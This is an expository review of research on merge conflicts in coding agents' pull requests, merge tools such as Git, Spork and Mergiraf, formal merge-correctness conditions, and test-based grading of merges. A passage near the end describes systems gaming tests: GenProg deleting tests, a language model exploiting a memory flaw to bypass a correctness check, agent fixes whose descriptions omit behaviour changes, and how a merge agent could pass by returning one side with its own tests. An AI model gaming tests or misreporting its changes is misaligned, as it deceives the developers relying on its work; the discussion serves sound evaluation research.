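In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) measured textual conflicts in agents' pull requests. They started from AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, and kept only requests that were still open or had been closed without merging. They could replay 107,026 of these against their target branches, and 29,609 (27.67%) conflicted.

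The 28% rate is probably higher than the conflict rate of agent-written code in general. It leaves out every request that a project accepted, and a conflict may be the reason a request is still open. Ogenrwot and Businge also merged open requests into the current version of the target branch, so a request that nobody had touched for months had to fit with everything that had changed since. Comparing 28% with the 14% to 19% from the studies of Java projects does not show that agents cause more conflicts than people, because those studies counted completed merges and AgenticFlict contains no requests written by people.

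Larger requests in the sample conflicted more often, but most of the increase occurred among small changes. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted. The conflict rate rose from 9.9% in the group with a median of 2 lines to almost 30% in the group with a median of 25. It levelled off at 32% to 33% for medians between 46 and 185 lines, and was slightly lower for the largest requests.

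The rates also differed between agents:

| Agent | Requests replayed | Textual conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 20% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 23% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 26% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 32% |

Codex wrote 69% of these requests, so the overall rate is largely Codex's rate. The comparison doesn't adjust for the requests' size, age or project, and people may give different agents different work.

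Two agents working at the same time can also conflict with each other. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied this in a smaller part of AIDev, 33,596 requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same project. Ten projects accounted for 91% of all such pairs, so Xu and colleagues sampled only one pair from each project. They tried to merge the two requests in each of the 747 sampled pairs and obtained a result for 716. Of the 601 pairs written by a single agent, 119 (19.8%) conflicted, compared with 48 of the 115 pairs (41.7%) written by two different agents.

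A few months later, the same three researchers weakened the evidence that different companies' agents work badly together. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, compared the two types of pair within the same 60 projects and found that 17 same-agent pairs and 26 mixed pairs conflicted. A difference of that size could well be chance (p = 0.078), and they no longer claim that mixing agents makes conflicts more likely. Mixed pairs are also rare, at 0.5% of all the pairs that were open at the same time.

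Subramanian and colleagues also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two agents had not edited any of the same files. This happens because the requests start from different versions of the project. Suppose one agent starts from January's version and another from March's. Their last common version is January's, so the March agent's side of the merge includes everything other contributors changed in between, and any of those changes can conflict with the January agent's edits. To check this, the researchers tried to move both agents' own edits onto the common version and merge them again. They were able to move the edits for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. So at least 48 of the 167 conflicts, or 29%, came from out-of-date branches rather than from the two agents' own edits.

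The same paper has the most useful figures on agents' work that projects accepted. Subramanian and colleagues replayed 5,936 pairs of merged requests that had edited a common source file, and 21.1% of the pairs conflicted. The rate rose from 10.3% for pairs with up to 1,000 changed lines to 34.3% for pairs with more than 20,000, and from 5.0% for pairs that shared one source file to 24.0% for pairs that shared six or more.

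In a pilot with 162 of these conflicts, they also compared the conflicting hunks with the project's final code. Keeping the later request's side matched the final code exactly in 49.6% of the hunks, keeping the earlier one in 28.4%, and keeping both in 12.8%. In 23.8% of the hunks, none of the three matched. This is close to what Shen and colleagues saw in human-written code, where most conflicts need only a choice between existing edits and a minority need new code.

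### How often semantic conflicts go unreported

None of the studies of agents' pull requests built the merged versions or ran their tests, so they give no rate for build conflicts or semantic conflicts. For human-written code, the rate of test failures after a clean merge ranges from 33 in 101,332 (0.03%) in the study by Shen and colleagues to 109 in 1,428 (7.6%) in the one by Brun and colleagues. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often semantic conflicts occur, because some of the 109 failures may have existed before the merge, and at least 28 of the 46 conflicts that caused the 33 failures were compile errors.

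Both studies also depend on the projects' existing tests. The price cache merge, for example, would probably count as a success in both. Better tests would find more semantic conflicts, but a researcher would still have to work out which changes in behaviour were intentional. Project histories may also lack the worst cases, if reviewers caught them before they were recorded.

Agents add a type of case that could be common, in which two agents work on the same task. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of concurrently open pull requests in AIDev with nearly identical titles, which suggests this kind of duplication. In 79.6% of these pairs, the agents edited no file in common. Git will often merge such a pair without reporting a conflict, and nobody has checked how many of the merged programs do the same job twice, like the two bug fixes that each add 1 to x.

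## How merge tools work and which edits they lose

A merge tool first matches the parts of base, left and right that correspond to each other, and then combines the two sides' changes. Tools differ mainly in what they treat as a part, which can be a line, a whole method or a single number. Take a shop program with a short Java method for the delivery fee:

```
int fee() {
    return 5;
}
```

Left raises the fee to 6. Right renames the method to deliveryFee. The merged version should contain a method called deliveryFee that returns 6.

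Git compares files line by line, and it reports a conflict here because the two edits are on neighbouring lines. If a few unchanged lines separated the method's name from the return statement, Git would combine the edits correctly. Many unnecessary conflicts in line-based merging result from the layout of the text.

### Matching methods by name

*Semistructured* tools represent a program as a tree of classes and methods but keep the inside of each method as plain text. *Semistructured Merge* (Apel, Liebig and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach with a tool called FSTMerge. It combines the trees of the three versions by matching methods that have the same name and parameters, then merges the text of matched methods line by line. In the paper's example, left adds a method called top to a class and right adds a method called size in the same place. Git reports a conflict because it can't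 determine which should come first. FSTMerge keeps both, since the order of methods in a Java class makes no difference.

This kind of matching fails when a method is renamed. In the delivery example, fee exists in base and left, but right contains only deliveryFee, so FSTMerge treats the rename as a deletion plus an unrelated addition. Left then appears to have edited a method that right deleted, so FSTMerge would report a conflict even if the edits were far enough apart for Git to merge them. Apel and colleagues tested 180 merges from 24 projects. FSTMerge reduced conflicts in 60% of the merges but increased them in 26%, and they attribute the increase to renaming.

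Matching by name also finds some conflicts that Git misses. *MergirafSemi* (Lopes, Accioly and Borba, 2026) describes a case where two developers each add a method with the same name and parameters in different parts of a file. Git keeps both methods. In Python, the later definition replaces the earlier one, so one developer's method never runs. A semistructured tool matches the two methods and reports the conflict.

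### Matching whole syntax trees

A *structured* tool also breaks the body of each method into nodes. Its syntax tree for the delivery method has a node for the method, a node below that for the return statement, and a node below that for the number 5. JDime does this for Java. In *LastMerge*, Duarte, Borba and Cavalcanti (2025) built a tool of the same name on JDime's algorithms. It can handle many languages because it uses a parser with grammars for more than 350 of them. To add a language, someone has to specify which nodes can change order and which part of a node identifies it.

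Both tools match trees from the top down. When two nodes match, the tool looks for the largest possible set of matching pairs among their children, and repeats this at each level. It then goes through the matched trees, keeps what either side added, and reports a conflict if one side changed a node that the other removed. This resolves some conflicts within a single line. If one side makes a method public and the other makes it static, Git reports a conflict, but a structured tool produces a public static method, since Java allows both.

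LastMerge still reports a conflict in the delivery example because it identifies a method by its name and parameter types. JDime has trouble with renames too. *Spork* (Larsén, Falleri and colleagues, 2022) describes a merge in which left had edited a test method and right had corrected a typo in the method's name. JDime reported a conflict that showed only left's version and put right's renamed version outside it, so a developer who looked only at the conflict would not see the rename. Matching level by level also fails when code moves to a different depth in the tree, such as when one side wraps it in an if-block. *Mastery* (2022) found such shifted code in 38.54% of 40,533 merges.

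Loose and strict matching fail in different ways, so stricter matching would not solve the problem. Duarte and colleagues describe a class with two constructors (methods that create an object). Each side had deleted one constructor and edited the other. JDime matched constructors by name alone, and all constructors of a class share its name, so it paired the one remaining on each side and merged them without a conflict. The result used a variable that the left side had deleted, and it did not compile. LastMerge also compares parameters, and it reported the conflict.

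### How Spork loses an edit

Larsén and colleagues built Spork, a structured tool for Java that handles the rename correctly. It uses the GumTree matching algorithm, which pairs large identical subtrees first and then pairs the nodes above them if enough of their contents match. The methods fee and deliveryFee can therefore match despite their different names.

Spork stores the structure of each tree as triples of a parent, one of its children and the next child, with markers for the start and end of each list of children. It stores the content of each node, such as a name or a number, separately. To merge, Spork pools the triples and contents of all three versions. When two entries contradict each other, it removes the one that occurs in base, since the other must be a change made by one side. If neither occurs in base, both sides made a change, and Spork reports a conflict.

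In the delivery example, all three versions have the same structure and differ only in their contents. The pool has two names for the method, fee and deliveryFee, and two values for the number, 5 and 6. Spork removes fee and 5 because they are in base, which correctly leaves deliveryFee and 6.

Now suppose that right deletes the method from this file, and that it was the only one in a class called Shop:

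| Version | Triples for the children of Shop |
| --- | --- |
| Base | (Shop, start, fee), (Shop, fee, end) |
| Left | (Shop, start, fee), (Shop, fee, end) |
| Right | (Shop, start, end) |

Right's triple contradicts the other two, and Spork removes both because they are in base. Left's new value, 6, is still in the pool, but Spork rebuilds the program by following the triples from the top, and no triple leads to fee any more. The merged version therefore has no fee method, and Spork reports no conflict. This is a *lost edit*, a change by one side that is missing from a clean merge.

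The loss is harmless if the shop no longer charges for delivery. But right's programmer may have moved the method to another file. Spork merges one file at a time, so it doesn't connect the deletion in one file with the new code in the other. In that case, the merged program compiles but charges 5 instead of left's new fee of 6, which violates the input-output condition.

Larsén and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which Spork inherited from 3DM, an algorithm for merging XML documents. In an example from Duarte and colleagues, left changed the type of the variable timeElapsed and used it in a new place, while right deleted the variable. Spork kept both the deletion and the new use, so the merged program didn't compile. If left had only changed the type, the merged program would have compiled, but left's edit would have been lost.

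JDime loses edits to comments. In one merge, both sides had updated the years in a file's copyright notice, the left to 2019 and the right to 2020. Spork reported a conflict, but JDime left the notice out of the merged file without reporting one.

### Mergiraf's extra checks

Mergiraf, a newer tool, applies Spork's method to many languages. According to Mergiraf's *Architecture*, the tool keeps a list of deleted nodes while it rebuilds the program. It then reports a conflict if the other side changed any of them and the changed code has not moved elsewhere in the same file. The documentation's example is a program for repairing a bicycle tyre. Left makes the program wait longer for the glue to dry, and right replaces the inner tube instead of patching it. Right's version is probably what everyone wants, but Mergiraf reports a conflict because the deleted code might now be in another file.

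Mergiraf tries a line-based merge first and matches syntax trees only if that merge produces a conflict. It normally returns a clean merge unchanged, though its home page mentions one exception, for merges that create duplicates, such as two methods with the same signature. Starting with a line-based merge makes Mergiraf fast, but it also means that the tool repeats most of the mistakes Git makes without reporting a conflict.

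Mergiraf also produces some faulty merges of its own when it matches trees. Lopes and colleagues compared it with a semistructured variant that treats method bodies as text, on 21,615 merges in five languages. Mergiraf merged 84.1% without a conflict, and the variant merged 80.0%. But in 403 cases Mergiraf produced a faulty merge where the variant reported a conflict, while the reverse happened in 130.

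### Matching refactorings

IntelliMerge represents a Java program as a graph. The nodes are classes, methods and variables, and the edges are relations between them, such as a class containing a method. It matches nodes using rules for common refactorings and a similarity score, merges the matched nodes, and writes the graph back as text. It can merge the delivery example if the similarity score for fee and deliveryFee is high enough. If it matches the wrong nodes because of the score, it can create new conflicts or miss real ones.

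*Operation-based Refactoring-aware Merging* (Ellis, Nadi and Dig, 2021) presents an alternative called RefMerge. It uses a separate program to detect the refactorings on each side, undoes them, merges the remaining changes with Git, and then reapplies the refactorings. In the delivery example, undoing the rename makes right identical to base, so Git takes left's version, which returns 6. RefMerge then renames the method to deliveryFee.

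Ellis and colleagues tested RefMerge and IntelliMerge on 2,001 merges in which refactoring had contributed to a conflict. RefMerge resolved or reduced conflicts in 25% of the merges and IntelliMerge in 24%. But IntelliMerge increased the number of conflicting lines in 30% of the merges, compared with 11% for RefMerge. RefMerge's increases came partly from undoing moves, which can create a conflict.

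### Four conditions for a complete merge

Counting conflicts can't reveal lost edits, and a tool scores better when it loses them, because dropping one side's edit leaves one fewer conflict to report. A tool that replaced every file with the same arbitrary text would never report a conflict. *On the Correctness of Software Merge*, by Akira Mori and Masatomo Hashimoto, therefore proposes a criterion for the merged program itself.

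The criterion comes from category theory, where a *pushout* is the most general way to combine two structures that share a part. For a merge, this means a program that contains both sides' changes and nothing more, so any other way of combining them would take further edits. Mori and Hashimoto require the merged version to parse (follow the language's grammar) and the nodes of its syntax tree to meet four conditions.

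A simplified version of their cooking example shows what the conditions rule out. The base recipe is to heat oil, fry chicken and add vegetables. The left version adds soy sauce after the chicken, and the right version replaces the chicken with pork. The correct merge is to heat oil, fry pork, add soy sauce and add vegetables.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
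| No extra insertion | everything in the merged version is in left or right | the soy sauce appears twice |
| No missed insertion | everything that either side added is in the merged version | there is no soy sauce |
| No extra deletion | everything that both sides kept is in the merged version | there are no vegetables |
| No missed deletion | nothing that either side deleted is in the merged version | the chicken is still there |

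Together the conditions determine exactly which nodes the merged version contains. If each version is a set of nodes, then

merged = (left ∩ right) ∪ (left − base) ∪ (right − base)

where ∩ means the nodes that two versions share, ∪ combines sets, and − removes the nodes of the second set from the first.

Spork's lost edit violates the second condition, since the left version added the number 6 and the merged version doesn't contain it. No tool could satisfy all the requirements in that case, because a program that kept the 6 but not the method around it would not parse. The only correct response is to report a conflict.

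The formula leaves out the order of the nodes. If the tax and the fixed discount from the shop example are each added on a new line, a merge that keeps both lines in either order meets all four conditions.

### Testing the tools against the conditions

Mori and Hashimoto ran eight existing tools and their own, d3j, on 43,774 file merges from 76 open-source Java projects. The table shows seven of the nine. (jFSTMerge is a later version of FSTMerge.)

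| Tool | Clean merges | Did not parse | Violated a condition | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git | 31,533 | 0 | 40 | 31,493 |
| jFSTMerge | 31,680 | 76 | 171 | 31,433 |
| JDime | 36,992 | 89 | 128 | 36,775 |
| IntelliMerge | 37,541 | 19,565 | 5,265 | 12,711 |
| Mastery | 39,098 | 9 | 270 | 38,819 |
| Spork | 39,361 | 213 | 1,573 | 37,575 |
| d3j | 39,541 | 0 | 0 | 39,541 |

Git had only 40 violations, and 37 were extra insertions. In Mori and Hashimoto's example, one side added new code, the other happened to rewrite nearby code so that it read the same, and Git kept both copies. JDime mostly lost code, as 107 of its 128 violations were missed insertions. Most of IntelliMerge's violations were missed deletions, and more than half of its clean merges didn't parse, because they contained duplicated elements.

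Spork produced the second-highest number of clean merges, only 180 fewer than d3j, but it falls behind Mastery when faulty merges are excluded. Of Spork's 1,573 violations, 840 included a missed insertion, which Mori and Hashimoto think may come from the way 3DM handles deletions. Spork merged about 7,800 more files than Git without a conflict, but it also produced about 1,700 more clean merges that were faulty.

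The effect is larger where refactoring is common. On 2,459 merges of this kind from 20 projects, Spork produced the most clean merges, 1,309 compared with d3j's 1,150. But 246 of Spork's either didn't parse or violated a condition, which leaves 1,063. Mori and Hashimoto explain that a program often still compiles after Spork drops one side's edits, so the merge looks successful. IntelliMerge, the tool designed for refactoring, produced 686 clean merges, of which 130 passed.

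The zeros for d3j are weaker evidence than the other results, because Mori and Hashimoto designed it to produce merges that meet these conditions. It reports a conflict whenever one of 32 rules for Java indicates that the result might be invalid, and they refined the rules by inspecting merges during development. The program that checks the conditions compares trees by the same method as d3j, so both can make the same error if that method pairs the wrong nodes. For other tools, the checker may count harmless differences as violations. Spork and JDime rewrite some expressions when they turn a tree back into text, and Mori and Hashimoto wrote corrections for about 20 such patterns but may have missed others. They checked only a sample of the results by hand.

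### Complete merges that don't work

A merge can meet all four conditions and still be broken. In the mult example, Git's merge contains the new name, the new call and everything that both sides kept, yet the program doesn't compile. The conditions can reveal lost edits, but they don't show that the merged program behaves as either side intended.

They also reject the obvious repair, which is to make the new call use multiply. The repaired call is in neither left nor right, so it counts as an extra insertion. Developers resolve most build conflicts with small fixes of this kind.

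The same problem affects the comparison with human programmers. Mori and Hashimoto took 2,582 Java merges in which Git had reported a conflict and applied the criterion to the developers' resolutions. Of these, 711 failed. Fifteen didn't parse, in some cases because the developer had left Git's conflict markers in the file, and the other 696 violated a condition. The developers still did better than d3j by this measure, since 1,871 of their merges passed, compared with 1,652 of d3j's.

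d3j could merge 328 of the 696 violations without a conflict. Mori and Hashimoto inspected 50 of these, and in every one the developer had combined both sides correctly and then added new code. They suggest that developers often notice a useful change on one side and apply it in more places. Such additions may be unrelated to the merge, or the merged program may need them, for example when a new call uses an old name.

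In the remaining 368 cases, d3j reported a conflict. The researchers also inspected 50 of these, and in 49 the developer had only picked from the existing changes, often keeping one side's and dropping the other's. The criterion can't distinguish an edit the developer may have meant to drop from one that Spork lost, because both are missing from the merged version. In the last of the 50, the left version had added new cases to a switch statement, which selects code according to a value, while the right version had turned the statement into a series of if-statements. The developer preserved the purpose of both changes by rewriting the new cases as if-statements, but the criterion counts this as a failure.

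## Grading merges by running tests

A more direct way to judge a merged program is to run it. Schesch and colleagues built their 2024 evaluation of merge tools on this idea, and later studies have adopted the method. They replayed old merges with each tool, ran the projects' own test suites on the results, and sorted every merge into one of three classes:

- A *correct* merge has no reported conflict, builds, and passes its tests.
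- An *unhandled* merge has at least one reported conflict, which leaves work for a person.
- An *incorrect* merge has no reported conflict, but it fails to build, fails a test, crashes or runs out of time.

Brun and colleagues had tested clean merges years earlier, but most evaluations of merge tools still counted every clean merge as a success.

A merge tool's output can contain both a conflict and a mistake elsewhere. To find these cases, Schesch and colleagues applied a second tool that resolves a few simple kinds of conflict. If it resolved all the remaining conflicts and the tests then failed, they changed the merge's label from unhandled to incorrect. In hundreds of these runs that they inspected, the second tool never caused the failure.

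### Choosing merges whose two sides work

The projects came from two collections, one of popular code on GitHub and one of projects that follow good engineering practice. Most of them dropped out along the way:

| Filter | Projects left | Merges left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Java projects in the two collections | 42,092 | |
| The latest version passes its tests within 30 minutes | 4,072 | 294,714 |
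| The merge involves changes to a Java file | 1,653 | 21,860 |
| Left and right both pass their tests | 1,120 | 6,045 |

The published results add up to 5,983 merges, 62 fewer than the last row. Duarte and colleagues, who reused the dataset, also give 5,983.

The last filter is the most important because if the left and right versions both pass their tests and the merged version doesn't, the merge almost certainly caused the failure. Schesch and colleagues found no exception among the hundreds of failures they examined. Brun and colleagues had only assumed that both sides worked.

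The filters also favour larger merges. The median merge in the final sample has three files that both sides edited, compared with one among the 294,714 merges. This probably helps explain why Git reports a conflict in half of the sample, when the usual rate in open-source projects is about one in six.

Some tests are *flaky*, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next although the code hasn't changed. Schesch and colleagues allowed up to five runs and accepted a pass on any of them. Few merges needed the extra runs. Of 44,985 passing results, 256 first passed on the second run and 35 on the fifth. The rule keeps unrelated failures from counting against a merge tool, but it also hides bugs that appear only sometimes. If a merge introduces a bug that makes a test fail half the time, the merge still has a 31 in 32 chance of counting as correct.

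### What the tools got right and wrong

| Tool | Correct | Unhandled | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git | 2,748 (46%) | 3,078 (51%) | 157 (3%) |
| Spork | 3,260 (54%) | 2,080 (35%) | 643 (11%) |
| IntelliMerge | 1,434 (24%) | 1,582 (26%) | 2,967 (50%) |
| Imports | 2,904 (49%) | 2,910 (49%) | 169 (3%) |
| IVn | 3,011 (50%) | 2,803 (47%) | 169 (3%) |
| IVn, ignoring spaces | 3,116 (52%) | 2,665 (45%) | 202 (3%) |

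IntelliMerge's developers reported that it produced 59% fewer conflicting regions than Git. They measured success by counting conflicts, and they tested it only on merges where Git had failed and refactoring was part of the conflict. On a broader sample, half of its merges were wrong.

Spork left 998 fewer merges unhandled than Git. It produced 512 more correct merges and 486 more incorrect ones, so incorrect merges made up nearly half of the increase.

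The replays of project histories left open how often a clean merge fails, with estimates from 0.1% to 9%. In this study, at most 5.4% of the merges Git completed cleanly failed to build or failed a test. Both sides of each merge had passed beforehand, which removes the main doubt about the 9% estimate, although these merges are larger than most.

Schesch and colleagues wrote the last three tools in the table. Imports runs Git and then resolves conflicts among import statements, the lines at the top of a Java file that name the outside code it uses. It checks the rest of the file to find which imports the code needs, and can restore one that Git dropped. IVn also resolves conflicts between version numbers by choosing the higher one. Spork and IntelliMerge also handle imports specially, and Schesch and colleagues wanted to know how much that handling achieves on its own. Imports produced fewer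 correct merges than Spork, but only about a quarter as many incorrect ones. This advantage may not carry over to other languages, because import statements were involved in 93% of the merges in the sample.

Earlier evaluations had used only merges into a project's main branch. Schesch and colleagues added merges into other branches, including deleted ones that GitHub still stores, and these made up 41% of the sample. Every tool did worse on them. Git merged 53% correctly on main branches and 35% on other branches, while Spork merged 62% and 44% correctly. Almost all of the difference came from merges the tools left unhandled, and the share of incorrect merges hardly changed. Testing on main branches alone would therefore overstate every tool's performance but rank the tools in much the same order.

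### The effort score

Whether Spork is better than Git depends on how bad an incorrect merge is. Schesch and colleagues measure this by the work that a tool saves a developer. Say that resolving an unhandled merge costs one unit of work, a correct merge costs nothing, and an incorrect merge costs *k* units. The developer's total cost with a tool is then the number of unhandled merges plus k times the number of incorrect ones. Without any tool, the developer resolves every merge by hand, at one unit each. The effort score is the share of that work which the tool saves:

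effort score = 1 − (unhandled + k × incorrect) / all merges

A tool that gets everything right scores 1. A tool that reports a conflict every time scores 0, and one that makes more work than it saves scores below 0. Since the three classes add up to all merges, the formula can also be written as

effort score = (correct − (k − 1) × incorrect) / all merges

At k = 1, the score is the share of correct merges. Each increase of 1 in k lowers the score by the share of incorrect merges.

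Git and Spork score the same when their costs are equal:

3,078 + 157k = 2,080 + 643k

998 = 486k

k ≈ 2.05

Spork saves more work than Git if an incorrect merge costs less than about twice as much as an unhandled one, and less work if it costs more. These are the scores for several values of k, calculated from the counts above:

| Tool | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
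| Git | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Spork | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.11 | −0.42 |
| IntelliMerge | 0.24 | −0.26 | −1.74 | −4.22 |
| IVn | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| IVn, ignoring spaces | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Spork scores highest of the tools in the study only up to a k of about 1.3. From there to about 20, one of the two versions of IVn scores highest. Above a k of about 6, a developer would do better resolving every merge by hand than using Spork.

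The same calculation applies to a newer tool. Lopes and colleagues compared their semistructured variant of Mergiraf with line-based merging in five languages. In 1,096 cases, line-based merging reported a conflict and the variant produced a clean merge that they could grade. Of these merges, 234 were acceptable and 862 failed to build or failed a test. Where only line-based merging was clean, 69 merges were acceptable and 70 failed. Lopes and colleagues count both kinds of error without weighting either. On these counts, the variant saves work over line-based merging only if k is below about 1.2.

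### The missing value of k

Nobody seems to have measured k. Schesch and colleagues expect it to be well above 1, because a reported conflict shows the developer where to look, while an incorrect merge first has to cause a failure that someone then traces back. They left the measurement to future work. Three other papers bear on k, but none of them measures it:

- *WizardMerge* (2024) timed manual resolution in 277 conflict scenarios, with and without the help of a tool, and stopped the clock at 70 minutes. This concerns only the cost of unhandled merges.
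- *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives reasons to expect semantic conflicts to cost more than textual ones, but no figures.
- Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Merge-Bench*, consider what follows if a bad resolution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. A correct merge saves one unit compared with leaving the conflict in place, and an incorrect one costs k − 1 units more, so their assumption amounts to k = 3.

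A single k is also a rough average. Hires-Merge, one of the tools that Schesch and colleagues tested, works character by character and once combined two version numbers of a library into the nonexistent version 23.7.1. The build would probably fail at once with an error naming the missing library, so the mistake might cause less trouble than an ordinary conflict. A bug that customers find months later causes far more. If the tests detect both mistakes, the score counts each as one incorrect merge. If the tests miss the bug, the score counts that merge as correct.

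### Behaviour that no test checks

Test *coverage* is the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Schesch and colleagues measured it in 100 randomly chosen projects and found a mean of 53%. In a quarter of the projects it was 28% or less. If a merge goes wrong in code that no test executes, it counts as correct as long as it builds.

High coverage doesn't solve the problem, because a test can execute code without checking the behaviour that broke. For instance, the natural tests for the price cache merge execute all the code involved and still pass.

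Schesch and colleagues found a merge with a bug that tests are even less likely to catch. The program keeps lists of internet addresses in a cache shared by several threads, which are parts of the program that run at the same time. The left version locks the whole cache while it removes an address, so that other threads can't interfere. The right version adds a step that deletes a list from the cache once it is empty. Git reported a conflict, but a tool that combines edits on neighbouring lines merged the two changes cleanly and left the new step outside the lock. Another thread can now add an address to a list just after the program has found it empty, and the program then deletes the list along with the new address. This is a *race condition*, a bug that depends on which thread acts first. The merged version compiled and passed some tests. Even a test aimed at this bug might fail only sometimes,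 and under the five-run rule a single successful run would be enough for it to count as passed.

Weak tests also make a tool that merges aggressively look better than a cautious one. If the tests detected only half of each tool's incorrect merges, the true numbers would be 314 for Git and 1,286 for Spork, and Spork would fall behind Git at a k of about 1.03 instead of 2.05.

### Agents that pass without solving the task

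Most of the evidence on how often agents pass tests with incorrect code comes from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problem reports from GitHub. An agent reads a report and edits the program, and tests that the agent can't see are then run to check whether the problem is fixed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers have checked.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in Verified without fixing the reported problem. Other studies counted patches, the edits that agents submit. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), one study examined 251 patches by an early agent and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Another examined three systems on Verified and found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

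*SWE-ABS* (2026) used the most demanding tests and reports the largest figure. It ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests in Verified, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger ones. In one task, the program has to convert a password to text before using it. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

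These patches may be honest mistakes, but a system that has learned to satisfy tests can also exploit the tests. Schesch and Ernst give this as their main reason for grading merges without tests. They point to GenProg, an early program that searched for bug fixes by trial and error. Most of its fixes passed by deleting part of the program or the tests, or by fitting the specific inputs the tests used. They also cite a language model that used a memory flaw to bypass the correctness check.

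Merging offers an even easier exploit. In the method of Schesch and colleagues, the merged output includes the test files, and the dataset contains only merges whose left version passes its tests. A tool that always returned the left version, with its tests, would therefore count as correct on every merge. None of the tools they compared does this, but an agent that learns from test results might, especially since developers themselves often resolve a conflict by keeping one side. Running both sides' tests, from copies that the agent can't edit, would make this exploit much harder. But it would also fail some good merges, where one side had deliberately changed a behaviour that the other side's tests still expect.

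### Accepted fixes that changed behaviour

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied pull requests from AIDev in which agents try to make programs in real projects faster. "Merged" in the title means that a maintainer accepted the pull request, so each one is a single change, not a combination of two branches. The study is still relevant here because a speed-up, like a merge, should preserve existing behaviour unless someone meant to change it.

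Qi and colleagues took 30 accepted fixes that came with changes to tests, rebuilt each program as it was before and after the fix, and timed the same operation at three sizes. At the largest size, 18 fixes delivered the improvement, 3 fell short of the speed-up they claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower.

The tests that came with the fixes couldn't have revealed this. In 17 of the 28 cases where they ran on the old code, they passed without the fix. One agent added a test that allows a function 100 milliseconds for a job that took about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix.

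Qi and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour by generating new tests for every changed line and running them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a behaviour change that the agent's description didn't mention. In 10 of the 14, the new version failed or returned a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. One fix to java-util, a library of general-purpose Java code, replaced a search through every key with a binary search, which is faster but needs sorted keys. The new version can't find a key inserted in descending order. The fixes' own tests executed a median of 89% of the changed lines that mattered for speed, so low coverage doesn't explain why they missed these changes.

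Qi and colleagues chose 30 fixes that they could build and run without a network or a database, so the sample is not random and favours small changes. The 14 fixes that changed behaviour show that such changes can get past both the tests and the maintainer, but 14 in 30 is not an estimate of how often agents' fixes change behaviour.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags tasks in Verified whose tests seem to require details that are missing from the problem report. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap stays above 50 percentage points among tasks of similar difficulty. This suggests that some of the rejected patches were correct, though a low success rate can't prove it.

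Grading merges by running tests can produce the same error. Schesch and colleagues would have to count the merge with the reworded error message as incorrect, although only the test for the old wording was wrong. Some of the 157 Git merges they counted as incorrect may also have failed only because a test was wrong.

### The case for tests

Still, a failing test is good evidence of a bad merge when both sides passed beforehand, and a researcher can collect that evidence for thousands of merges without understanding any of the programs. The alternatives that Schesch and colleagues considered don't scale as well. Proofs take too much effort for whole programs, and people who judge merges by hand struggle to assess unfamiliar code and may favour their own tool.

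Tests also accept any program with the required behavior, however it is written. In the mult example, the obvious repair passes a test that calls the function but does not satisfy the four conditions of Mori and Hashimoto.

A merge that passes the tests is better described as *plausible* than *correct*. Researchers who study automatic bug fixing call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and reserve "correct" for one that does what the programmer intended. By that usage, Git produced 2,748 plausible merges, and an unknown number of them are correct.

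Most of the evidence that tests are weak came from running better ones. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* and the generated tests of Qi and colleagues revealed mistakes that the original tests had missed, so researchers can partly fix a poor test suite. They can also check patches against written requirements. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that combines hidden tests with a list of requirements from the project's maintainers, such as not breaking existing features. A patch that fails an essential requirement scores zero even if it passes the tests.

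Recent studies of merge tools combine tests with the project's history. Lopes and colleagues call this the "current gold standard", while admitting that the tests are only as strong as the project's suite. When one tool reports a conflict and another merges cleanly, Duarte and colleagues first compare the clean merge with the one the developers committed, and accept it if the two match. Otherwise they run the tests, and accept the merge if the tests pass. A merge that differs from the developers' version can therefore be accepted with a bug that the tests don't reach.

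## Grading merges against the developer's own resolution

A researcher can grade a proposed merge by comparing it with the developer's resolution instead of running tests. This also works for old code that no longer compiles and for code without tests.

Studies differ in how close a merge has to be. Suppose the developer resolved the delivery example like this:

```
int deliveryFee() {
    return 6;
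}
```

The table shows three other ways to write the body of this method. Edit similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and n is the length of the longer text.

| Proposed body | Same text | Same without comments and spacing | Edit similarity | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return 6;` indented by two spaces | no | yes | 94% | 6 |
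| `int fee = 6; return fee;` | no | no | 68% | 6 |
| `return 5;` | no | no | 97% | 5 |

The last proposal omits left's edit but is the most similar to the developer's version, while the second, which is correct, is the least similar.

### Exact text

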